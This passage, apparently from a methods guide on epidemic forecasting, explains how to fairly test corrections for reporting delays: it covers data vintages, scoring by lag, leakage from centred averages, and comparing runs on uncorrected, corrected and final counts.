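A forecaster could use different targets for training and scoring. For example, they could train a regression on 14-day counts, add a small correction for later reports based on older data, and score the result against counts that are several months old. Publishing scores against both sets of counts would show how much of the error comes from the choice of target.

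Researchers should also score a correction only on weeks that have reached the chosen lag, because newer counts may still be incomplete. Suppose a researcher downloads the example data at the end of week 7, when the count for week 6 is 140, and treats that count as final. A correct backcast of 200 would then look 60 cases too high, and the uncorrected count would look perfect.

### What a fair test records

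*Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* distinguishes between three kinds of evidence that a signal gives early warning. An association lead means the signal moved ahead of the disease in past data. A predictive lead means it improved forecasts of data not used to fit the model. An operational lead means it still improves forecasts after allowing for delays and revisions. The same distinction applies to delay corrections, and many tests of them stop before the operational stage.

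The *Recommendations* advise researchers to analyse the data that were available in real time and to state how much those data later changed, because finished data show only best-case performance. They also warn that smoothing can bring in future data. A seven-day average centred on Wednesday uses figures from Thursday to Saturday, so a forecaster working on Wednesday could not have calculated it. An average of the latest seven days avoids this.

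For a delay correction, a fair test should record

- the vintage used on each forecast date, for the recent counts, the reported shares and any other signals,
- the definition of the final count, including its lag and the date of the download,
- the date on which the researchers fixed the settings, such as the length of the training window,
- nowcast scores for each lag and forecast scores for each number of weeks ahead,
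- scores for a simple baseline and for more than one period, since a method may work in one season and fail in the next.

Scoring each lag separately shows where a method helps, which an average can hide. Most corrections are nearly perfect for old weeks, where little is missing, so including many such weeks makes the differences between methods look small. Forecast errors also need to be separated by how many days ahead the forecast is, because they usually grow with that number. Plank and colleagues found this pattern in New Zealand's 2025 season for most of the quantities they forecast.

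A good nowcast score does not guarantee a good forecast score. Suppose the final counts for weeks 6 and 7 are 200 and 210. One method estimates 180 and 189, and another estimates 180 and 231. Both are off by 20 cases for week 6 and 21 for week 7. If a forecaster assumes the estimated growth rate from week 6 to week 7 will continue, the first method gives 198 cases for week 8 and the second gives 296. If the true growth rate of 5% continues, week 8 will have about 220 cases, so the forecast errors are 22 and 76 cases.

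The clearest way to measure a correction's benefit is to run the same forecasting model three times on each date, with the uncorrected vintage, the corrected vintage and the final counts. The first run shows the harm done by late reports, and the last shows the best result any correction could achieve. Osthus and colleagues used a similar design when they added search data to their flu forecasts. Without the run on final counts, a small improvement could mean either that the correction is poor or that late reports did little harm.
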